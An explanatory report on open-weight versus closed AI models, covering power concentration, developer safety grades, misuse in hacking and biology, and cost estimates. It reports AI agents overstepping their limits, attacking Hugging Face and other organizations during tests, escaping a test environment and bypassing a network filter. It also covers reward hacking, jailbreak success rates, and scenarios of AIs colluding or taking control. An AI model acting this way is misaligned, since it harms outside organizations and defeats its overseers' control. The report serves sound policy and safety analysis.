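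In Kahn's account, Amodei replied that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because training and serving powerful models takes so much computing power. He thought open models only partly solve this, since they need computing power too. He added that this was very different from expecting only one or a few companies to exist. Amodei has an interest in playing down open models, which compete with his own, but he was also admitting that his industry concentrates power.

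David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a broader version of this argument in *Nature* in 2024. They found that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI, because large companies still control much of the computing power, data, labour and software tools that developers need. They agreed that open models can make AI more transparent and let people build on existing systems, but warned that companies can use talk of openness to strengthen their own position.

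Their point applies more to some users than to others. Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, so a reporter or a judge can use it without asking a cloud company. A ministry answering a million citizens a day, or a company running thousands of copies to find flaws in its software, would need a data centre. If it rented one from an American cloud company, an American order might stop it using the open model as well. The French council similarly says that the data centres now being built in France will do little for French independence if American companies use most of their computing power.

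Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The deal is due to close in the first half of 2027, and Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips and cloud services. The inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may end without any action.

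If the deal goes through, Nvidia will own the main library of open models and make most of the hardware that people run them on. Its ownership of the library is probably less worrying, because people keep the models they have already downloaded and other websites can host the same files. Chips are much harder to replace, although Google designs its own with Broadcom and Advanced Micro Devices sells a rival product. For now, Nvidia has a reason to keep open models widely available because it wants to sell chips.

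### Relying on Chinese developers

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a European company that replaces Claude with DeepSeek may only be changing which foreign country it relies on. The Centre for Future Generations warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another", and wants Europe to have alternatives to both American and Chinese models.

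The two kinds of dependence differ, though. The US government could cut people off from Fable 5 overnight because the model ran on Anthropic's servers, but the Chinese government can't recall a model that a hospital in Lyon has already downloaded. It could stop DeepSeek from releasing the next one, but the hospital would have time to look for a replacement. Customers who use DeepSeek's own service could still be cut off, though they could move to another company that hosts the same model.

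A downloaded model can still serve its developer's government in other ways. It might avoid subjects that Beijing censors, or contain a hidden weakness. Users can look for such problems and train some of them away, but they can't be sure of finding them all. For military or police work, this is a strong reason to avoid models from a hostile state.

Some American officials have considered keeping Chinese open models out of the United States. Brookings opposes a ban and compares it to the high US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have left Americans with higher prices and less choice. A ban would remove some of the closest followers from the leading companies' home market. It also would not reduce the danger that worries Amodei most, that the Chinese government will use AI to gain military superiority, because the government could do that without American customers.

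Relying on open Chinese models shifts some power to China, but less than relying equally on a closed Chinese service would. Other countries are better off with a choice of American and Chinese suppliers than with only one of the two. A third supplier would make them safer still, but the usual candidate, France's Mistral, trails the American leaders.

### When progress speeds up

A lag of a few months is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If a measure of capability, such as the length of task a model can finish, doubles every *D* months, a leader that is *L* months ahead scores 2^(*L*/*D*) times as high as the follower.

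If a follower is four months behind and capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower (2^(4/4) = 2). If AI begins to do most AI research and capability doubles every month, the same four-month lag makes the leader 16 times as capable (2^(4/1) = 16). The follower would have to cut its lag to one month to bring the gap back to twofold.

A follower may really be about eight months behind if the leader's staff have been using a new model privately, so the table also shows that lag.

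| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage after a 4-month lag | Leader's advantage after an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 256 times |

These figures apply only if the follower also speeds up, a few months after the leader. If the follower has too few chips to automate its own research at the same rate, the gap will be wider. But a model that can finish tasks 16 times as long is not necessarily 16 times as powerful.

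If AI progress sped up, courts and customers would not speed up with it. The appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic about six and a half months after the Pentagon made it. If capability doubles every four months, it roughly triples in that time. If it doubles every month, it grows about ninetyfold, and the systems in dispute would hardly resemble the current ones by the time the judges ruled. A business that needs a year to change supplier would face the same problem.

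Competition restrains a leader in an ordinary market because the leader needs its customers' money. During rapid AI progress, a leading developer might gain more by keeping its best model for its own research than by selling it. Customers couldn't then pressure it by threatening to stop buying that model. Anyone trying to resist the leader would also need a model that could match the leader's in a direct contest, which is a much higher standard than most customers set.

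Followers could still catch up if the leader's progress slowed, unless it had already used its lead to do something irreversible.

### Whether AI systems would hold one another in check

Altman originally hoped that many AI systems would restrain the occasional dangerous one, an idea that goes beyond competition between companies. Bostrom considered a version of this idea in which an AI escapes its designers' control. If many other systems have similar abilities, they might restrain it.

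He found the argument weak as a case for openness, because having many AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will act in people's interests. He pointed out that competition among large numbers of modern humans did little to help the other human-like species that once shared the planet with them.

He also noted that AIs built from the same template could all have the same flaw. Suppose five systems watch for attacks, and each misses one attack in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one attack in 100,000 gets past all five (0.1^5). If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten gets past all five, the same as with a single system.

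Openness can make shared flaws more likely, because laboratories that can copy one another's code have less reason to write their own. Bostrom thought the overall effect of openness on the diversity of AI systems was ambiguous, since it could produce more developers but also more similar designs.

Events since then support both halves of his prediction. There are now many capable open models, but distillation may pass a leader's mistakes on to its followers. Use can also concentrate in one free model. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 5 to 11 October, according to Global Times. According to the World Economic Forum article, open weights protect AI against the fragility of a monoculture, in which one flaw spreads everywhere, as when blight ravaged the American maize crop. But a popular open model could create a monoculture too.

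Even systems with different flaws may interact in unexpected ways. Bostrom cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when simple trading programs helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. More sophisticated systems could cause stranger failures, or cooperate with one another against the people relying on them to compete.

Bostrom suggested that if having several AIs did help, a single developer might be better placed to build them, since it could make sure none was much stronger than the rest. But he also said separate developers might do better, because a single developer has little reason to create an AI whose goals conflict with its own, while rival companies would naturally give their AIs different goals. Those AIs might then compete for customers, as companies do now.

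He doubted that such a balance would last without a state strong enough to enforce the law. The alternative he described resembles seventeenth-century Europe, with the AIs as the great powers and human populations as small principalities hoping to join the winning side. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects diffusion to protect people from a state, because the balance between AIs may depend on a state that behaves well.

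The Hugging Face investigation gives some support to Altman's hope, since a Chinese model helped people understand an attack by American models. It was useful partly because it did work that the Claude models had refused. But it did not prevent the attack, and human engineers directed it throughout. A network of AIs that watched one another and stepped in without being asked would need to be far more reliable, and fast enough to stop an attacker running a better model on many more chips.

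## Whether followers are less cautious than the leaders

The evidence only partly supports the common criticism that diffusion moves capability from careful developers to careless ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test their models more thoroughly than most of their followers do, and publish far more about the results. But independent reviewers rate xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, below two Chinese open-weight developers, and the AI agents known to have broken into other organizations' computers in the summer of 2026 belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic.

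### What counts as evidence of caution

Outsiders can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them. They can also see whether it tests models before release and lets independent experts test them. They can ask how well it protects its model weights from theft, whether it ever delays or withholds a product, and what it does after an accident.

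Some of this evidence is weak. A framework takes little effort to write, and a company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. An open-weight developer needs to secure its weights only until it releases them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo a release. An open-weight developer therefore has to do nearly all its safety work before release.

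A company may delay a release for reasons unrelated to caution. OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6, for example, was the US government's idea. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the limited release allowed time for tests of the model's abilities. The most convincing evidence of caution is a delay that costs the company money and that nobody ordered.

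### How independent reviewers grade the developers

The most detailed comparison is the *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table shows the overall results and three of the six areas graded.

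| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- |
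| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

The top three companies average about 2.3 and the three Chinese companies about 0.7, which supports the assumption that followers are less careful. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe. A developer's nationality is therefore a poor guide to its caution, as is its wealth.

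The leaders' grades are also mediocre. The reviewers found that no company had run controlled experiments to measure how much its flagship model would help people cause harm. OpenAI indicated that outside experts finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely.

The gap between leaders and followers depends a lot on what the reviewers looked at. On risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities, OpenAI and Google got a C+ while Z.ai and Alibaba got an F. On current harms, which covers models' scores on safety benchmarks and the damage they have reportedly done, Z.ai and Alibaba were one step behind OpenAI and Google and well ahead of Meta. This comparison probably makes the Chinese companies look slightly better than they are, because they have fewer users in the West and so attract fewer lawsuits and less press coverage there.

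Some of the indicators measure a company's attitude to campaigners as much as its caution. Companies gained credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey. The institute also admits that it cannot check most of what companies say about themselves, and that it is difficult to tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little about them.

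### Poor practice or poor disclosure

Chinese developers publish safety results for few of their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results out by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

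These figures are weak evidence of how much the companies test. SemiAnalysis included only specific results for a named model, and did not count a main model's tests toward its smaller versions. It warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). DeepSeek, for example, says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies.

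Its comparison of flagship models is better evidence on whether followers are less cautious. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published safety reports for some of their major releases. No major Chinese developer has released a frontier text model with public test results covering hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

Some Chinese testing happens out of public view. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, reported in July 2025 on 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and rated nine of them medium risk. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous, so a buyer can't tell which model did badly.

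Chinese companies must also pass security assessments before offering AI services to the public. But according to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. They don't require developers to assess, for instance, how a hacker could use a very capable model. A Chinese company can therefore comply fully and still do little about the dangers that most worry critics of diffusion.

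American companies have become less open as well. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score on an academic index of how much AI companies disclose fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored in the middle, and xAI scored 14. The researchers changed some of their criteria between the two years, which may explain part of the fall.

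Government testers can examine the models themselves, so their results don't depend on what developers disclose. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with requests such as writing malware in 95 to 100 per cent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

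Z.ai did better a year later. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when given 10 tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack, with no malicious purpose stated. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models, though still much more often than American ones. Z.ai had published no results of its own in any of these areas.

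Moonshot's safeguards looked weak too. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards did not stop K3 from trying to hack into systems.

Part of this gap comes from open release. The American companies run separate filters alongside their closed models, and CAISI left these on when it tested safeguards. A developer that publishes its weights cannot make users run such filters, and users can also remove the safeguards inside the model. So although the results show that GLM-5.2 is easier to misuse than Claude, Z.ai's engineers may have tried just as hard to prevent misuse.

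### Signs of change among Chinese developers

In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that several Chinese companies had held back hacking abilities that autumn. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

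They may have been obeying the government more than following their own judgement. In October the Chinese Ministry of Commerce had proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, as it had done before. Z.ai's behaviour is better evidence of caution. Before the company released GLM-5.3's weights in August, ahead of the proposal, it carried out security reviews and warned organizations about flaws in their systems.

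In November Z.ai also published Tse and colleagues' risk framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Four months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had reported that Z.ai had no risk framework. The new framework recommends that developers set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones. It addresses open-weight developers in general, so it is weaker evidence than a promise by Z.ai about its own releases would be.

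Z.ai has also become less open in one respect. It removed its public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, takes this as a sign that even a company that wants to disclose information can share only what the Chinese government allows.

### The leaders' own record in 2026

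OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI says it did not realise its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. An independent investigation by METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent also breached a government health portal.

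Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. These were basic failures to contain and monitor AI systems. Both companies had published safety frameworks and had just received the two highest grades from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers.

Followers' models show similar tendencies. Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites. Colville found that Chinese developers' technical papers describe agents misusing network access and crashing internal systems, but none describe an attack on an outside organization.

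This silence proves little, because China requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal rule requiring public disclosure either, so the American companies disclosed more than the law required. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests, based on China's handling of COVID-19, that Beijing would respond to a major AI incident by becoming more secretive. So nobody outside the companies and their governments can tell whether leaders or followers have had more accidents.

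The leading developers have stopped some of their work. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause most other work with its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in tests. Anthropic suspended its riskier training for several weeks.

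These delays are good evidence of caution because they were expensive and OpenAI and Anthropic announced them as their own decisions. But they came after the harm, and OpenAI's first pause did not prevent the incident in September.

OpenAI says that a main cause of the Hugging Face attack was reward hacking, in which an AI finds an unintended way to score well instead of doing the task properly. By December its GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking in a tracker run by the safety company Gray Swan, at 0.8 per cent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's best models scored 4.1 per cent. Open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia were among the worst, but xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are both closed, scored 50.9 and 62.8 per cent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models seem better behaved than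 their followers' models, but Google is also a leader, and its cheap Gemini model had a high rate of reward hacking.

The Future of Life Institute found that the leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Anthropic, for example, now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. One reviewer said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

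The assumption that leaders are careful and followers careless is therefore too simple. If a dangerous capability spread from Anthropic to DeepSeek, it would reach a company with weaker safeguards and less visible testing. If it spread from xAI to Z.ai, it might reach a more careful one. Keeping the capability with OpenAI would not guarantee that anyone could contain it.

### Why more developers could mean more risk

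Bostrom argued that a larger pool of capable developers is more likely to include one that goes ahead without safeguards. This could be true even if newcomers are as careful as the leaders. Suppose each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of going ahead without safeguards. The chance that at least one of *n* developers does so is then 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 14 per cent for 3 developers, 40 per cent for 10 and 64 per cent for 20.

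One company's restraint is also less effective when others have the same capability. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Real developers don't decide independently. They watch each other, hire each other's staff and often answer to the same government. If they all made the same choice, the chance that at least one of 20 developers was reckless would be 5 per cent, the same as for a single developer.

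A more realistic case lies between these extremes. Suppose that calm periods and races are equally likely, and that each developer has a 1 per cent chance of acting recklessly in a calm period and a 9 per cent chance in a race. The average is still 5 per cent. The chance that at least one acts recklessly is 35 per cent for 10 developers and 52 per cent for 20, so the problem is smaller but remains.

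The assumption that everyone is equally careful matters more. If ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance of acting recklessly, the chance that at least one does so is 40 per cent. If three leaders each have a 5 per cent chance and seven newcomers each have a 15 per cent chance, it rises to 73 per cent (1 − 0.95³ × 0.85⁷). Nobody knows the true figures, and the Future of Life Institute's grades do not measure the probability of recklessness. But the grades suggest that newcomers are less careful on average, and if so, a calculation that treats everyone as equally careful underestimates the risk.

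Followers could be safer because they usually reach a capability months after the leaders, who may by then have discovered a danger and published a way to handle it. Leaders could therefore make a larger pool of developers less dangerous by sharing their safety research. Keeping their other research secret would not by itself keep the pool small, because followers would probably still catch up some months later.

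Bostrom also worried that openness would make the race closer and leave a careful developer no time to pause. A developer with a four-month lead that spent six months on safety work would fall two months behind a rival that skipped it. The leaders' weakened pledges suggest that they feel this pressure. But OpenAI's pause in August lasted two weeks, which is well within a four-month lead. The leaders are also closer to each other than to the open-weight developers. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, so if either company had stopped for six months, the other would have overtaken it before any Chinese follower caught up.

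## Misuse when capability is available to everyone

A careful developer can still give a dangerous tool to careless or malicious users. If Z.ai tested a model as thoroughly as Anthropic does and then published the weights, it would have no control over what a criminal, a terrorist or a hostile government did with them.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

As AISI points out, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the power to monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can strip out the safeguards, and Tse and colleagues warn that one person who does so can share the altered model with many people who couldn't have altered it themselves. The original developer can't trace crimes back to these copies. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain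 a model on ordinary data.

Tse and colleagues expect the main danger from the most capable open models to come from well-funded groups, because running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. This argument is more convincing for retraining a model than for running one, since people who lack the hardware to run one can rent it.

Closed models can be misused too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model that customers could retrain. But OpenAI can change or withdraw the retraining service.

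### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing an AI model is the harm people would do in a year with the release minus the harm they would do without it. Criminals wrote fraudulent emails long before AI models were released, and if ten free models can already write convincing ones, an eleventh adds almost no risk. The first free model that can break into a well-defended hospital network could add a lot.

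The harm attributed to releasing a model depends on what would have happened otherwise. A company might reason that a rival will release a similar model next month, so its own release adds only a month of harm. If every company reasons like this, each release looks harmless, but together they may do serious damage. Comparing each model only with the one before it causes a similar problem. If each release raises expected harm by 10 per cent, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6 (1.1^10). A government that sets rules for all developers should therefore compare a world with such models to one without them.

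Gomes thinks restrictions could add risks by driving people to suppliers that nobody monitors. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and to a survey in which 69 per cent of organizations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both examples involve people evading controls on products that already existed, so they are weak evidence that a terrorist could get hold of a model whose weights nobody had released.

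### Evidence from biology

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured marginal risk fairly directly by randomly assigning 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks either with the help of AI models or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, which is four people against five if the groups were about equal in size. Mid-2025 models therefore gave novices no detectable help in finishing the work.

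The trial had so few successes that it would have missed a doubling of the success rate with AI, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, about three times in four. Hong and colleagues studied only beginners, so their result doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist stuck on one difficult step. The models they tested are also now more than a year old.

Results on written tests are more worrying than those of the trial. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) that several models available in mid-2025 outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Together, these results suggest that beginners fail in the laboratory mainly because they lack practical skill, which chatbots of that period could not teach them, though later models may do better.

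### Evidence from hacking

Evidence about hacking is more plentiful and more recent. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reported that the model had scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because of the model's capability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Yet Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking.

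A model can sometimes complete an attack even when its average attempt falls well short. UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI had used in earlier tests. K3 reached step 17 on average, further than GLM-5.2 but short of the 28.5 steps averaged by the best American models. K3 still completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times.

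A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, ten of them give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). But the simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. In a real company, the failed attempts might have set off an alarm.

Open models also make each attempt cheap. The testing company Vals ran several models against two simulated corporate networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report in WIRED. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users, achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent. The gap was wider in the harder exercise, which required getting from one company's network into another's. OpenAI's model achieved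 27 of the 31 objectives in that exercise, and DeepSeek's achieved 21.

An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model, so $10,000 would buy an attacker more than 3,000 attempts with DeepSeek but fewer than 600 with OpenAI's. A criminal looking for any badly defended victim might do better with the cheaper model, while a spy trying to enter one particular bank would want the stronger one.

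Hackers already use open models. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and to develop malware, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs of one group using DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws and another using it to map a company's internet domains. The firm had not recorded any attack with the more capable Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run.

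DeepSeek did not necessarily cause the doubling in attacks. The groups may also have hired more people, and TeamT5 can't always tell which model they used. Some hackers used closed American models instead. One company that sells hacking tools consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, and another group used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. Some hackers who use DeepSeek would have managed with something else, so its marginal risk is smaller than the total harm they do with it. But DeepSeek probably adds some risk, since TeamT5's chief analyst says that Western models take a lot more effort to misuse.

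People still do much of the work in AI-assisted hacking. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented a campaign in which a Chinese-speaking hacker had a DeepSeek model search for targets and start attacks on its own, but the impact Unit 42 confirmed came from the hacker's manual work. So far, open models seem to have sped up experienced hackers more than they have turned beginners into experts. Security firms' view may be distorted, though, because they pay most attention to groups they already know.

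### Whether wider access helps attackers or defenders

The offence-defence balance refers to whether wider access to a capability helps attackers or defenders more. In the letter Microsoft published, the signatories argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect, simulate and respond to attacks, and that open models let many teams find and repair flaws. In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei gave biology as his main counterexample. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years.

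The signatories have a good case for software, because a fix can be copied almost for free. When a browser's developer fixes a flaw, millions of computers can install the update automatically, and attackers have to find another way in. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, some in the widely used Linux operating system. Hugging Face used an open model to help investigate OpenAI's agents after closed models refused.

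Finding a flaw does not repair it. A volunteer who maintains a small program may not have time to deal with fifty new bug reports, and a hospital may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates its software. An attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has repaired. Wider access therefore probably helps defenders of well-maintained software, but it may help attackers against old equipment and small organizations with no security staff.

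Defenders don't always need open weights. OpenAI gives approved security teams models that it withholds from everyone else, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.3 until it released the weights. This gives defenders the capability first, but the developer decides who counts as a defender and may turn away a small company or a foreign government that needs help. Open models also let defenders analyse sensitive data on their own computers, as Tse and colleagues emphasize.

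Biology fits Amodei's claim better. AI may speed up the design of a vaccine, but the vaccine still has to be tested for safety in trials, manufactured and injected into huge numbers of people. Attackers face practical difficulties too, as the beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial did. Amodei's claim therefore depends on models that can help attackers overcome those difficulties, and nobody has yet shown that open models can.

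Both sides could be right, because the signatories' concrete claims about defence all concern computer security, while Amodei's example concerns disease.

Forged images and fraudulent messages are a third kind of misuse. Developers of closed models can mark what their models produce, but users of an open model can leave out the marks or remove them, which makes forgeries harder to detect and trace. Other free tools can already make convincing fakes, though, so another open model probably adds less risk here than in hacking or biology.

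### The lag as time to prepare

If open models will eventually be able to do what closed models do now, defenders can use the time before that happens to prepare. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, protecting model weights and building in safeguards.

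She replies that reaching any given level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper. A government can find the few companies able to build the most advanced AI, but it can't keep watch on everyone who will eventually be able to afford a model that guides a novice through an attack on a power grid. She imagines a world where building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants but would end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

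Toner would therefore use the buffer to prepare. Governments could help power and water operators improve their security, and encourage developers to build the best AI into defensive software before attackers have it. To guard against disease, they could monitor orders for synthetic DNA, fund vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpile protective equipment and watch more closely for outbreaks. She offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in either field. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for adaptation alongside controls on AI, because controls become less practical as the number of developers grows and also hinder good uses.

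AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking suggests roughly how long a buffer lasts. That is enough time to repair a browser, but it may not be enough for a large organization with thousands of old machines. Microsoft patched a Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt British hospitals that had not installed the patch. Four months would have given those hospitals twice as long, but they would still have had to find every vulnerable machine and update it without interrupting treatment.

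A more recent result shows how quickly that time can pass. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a simulated company network that had strong protections and no route deliberately left open for attackers. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

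GPT-6 Astra had come out in early September. If open models took four to seven months to match it, they would catch up between January and April 2027, one to four months after AISI's announcement. This may be too pessimistic. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Open models may also take longer than usual to match such a large improvement. But governments that wait for published test results still lose much of the time they have before open models catch up.

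Four to seven months is too short to develop a vaccine and give it to most of the population. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. A government could buy masks and improve disease monitoring in seven months if suppliers had spare capacity.

But the buffer in biology may be longer. AISI measured only hacking and warned against applying its estimate to other abilities. Toner also counts the buffer from when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be well before any model has it. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. By that count, governments had already had more than a year by the end of 2026.

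Toner would lengthen the buffer through better forecasting and modest delays before release. Z.ai's two-week delay was long enough for it to test GLM-5.3 and warn some organizations, but not for a water company to replace its control systems. Toner accepts that her strategy could fail if AI advances very fast, or if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

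### Greenblatt and Alexander on restricting releases

Greenblatt estimated that if developers released the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, about 100,000 more people would die each year on average than if only closed, well-guarded models had this ability.

Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a huge disaster. Greenblatt estimated that Covid-19 killed around 30 million people, and thought the open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would account for only 30,000 deaths a year, so his total implies either an increase closer to 0.3 points or some even deadlier outbreaks. He stressed that the estimate was uncertain because it depends heavily on how many fairly competent people want to start a pandemic. One reader thought his 0.1 figure was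 too low, while another pointed out that terrorists rarely choose the most destructive plan available.

Greenblatt valued the expected losses at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were worth that much. He still thought such releases would probably do more good than harm, because they might reduce the larger danger of AI systems taking control from humans. He put the chance of a takeover at about 30 per cent, and expected takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity. Open models might help by letting outside researchers study AI more closely and by showing the public what it can do.

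Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion. Each year of open releases would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced that toll by more than one part in 16,000. Because the required reduction is so small, Greenblatt's conclusion depends almost entirely on whether open models reduce the danger of takeover at all. They might increase it, since he concedes that they also help outsiders make AI more capable.

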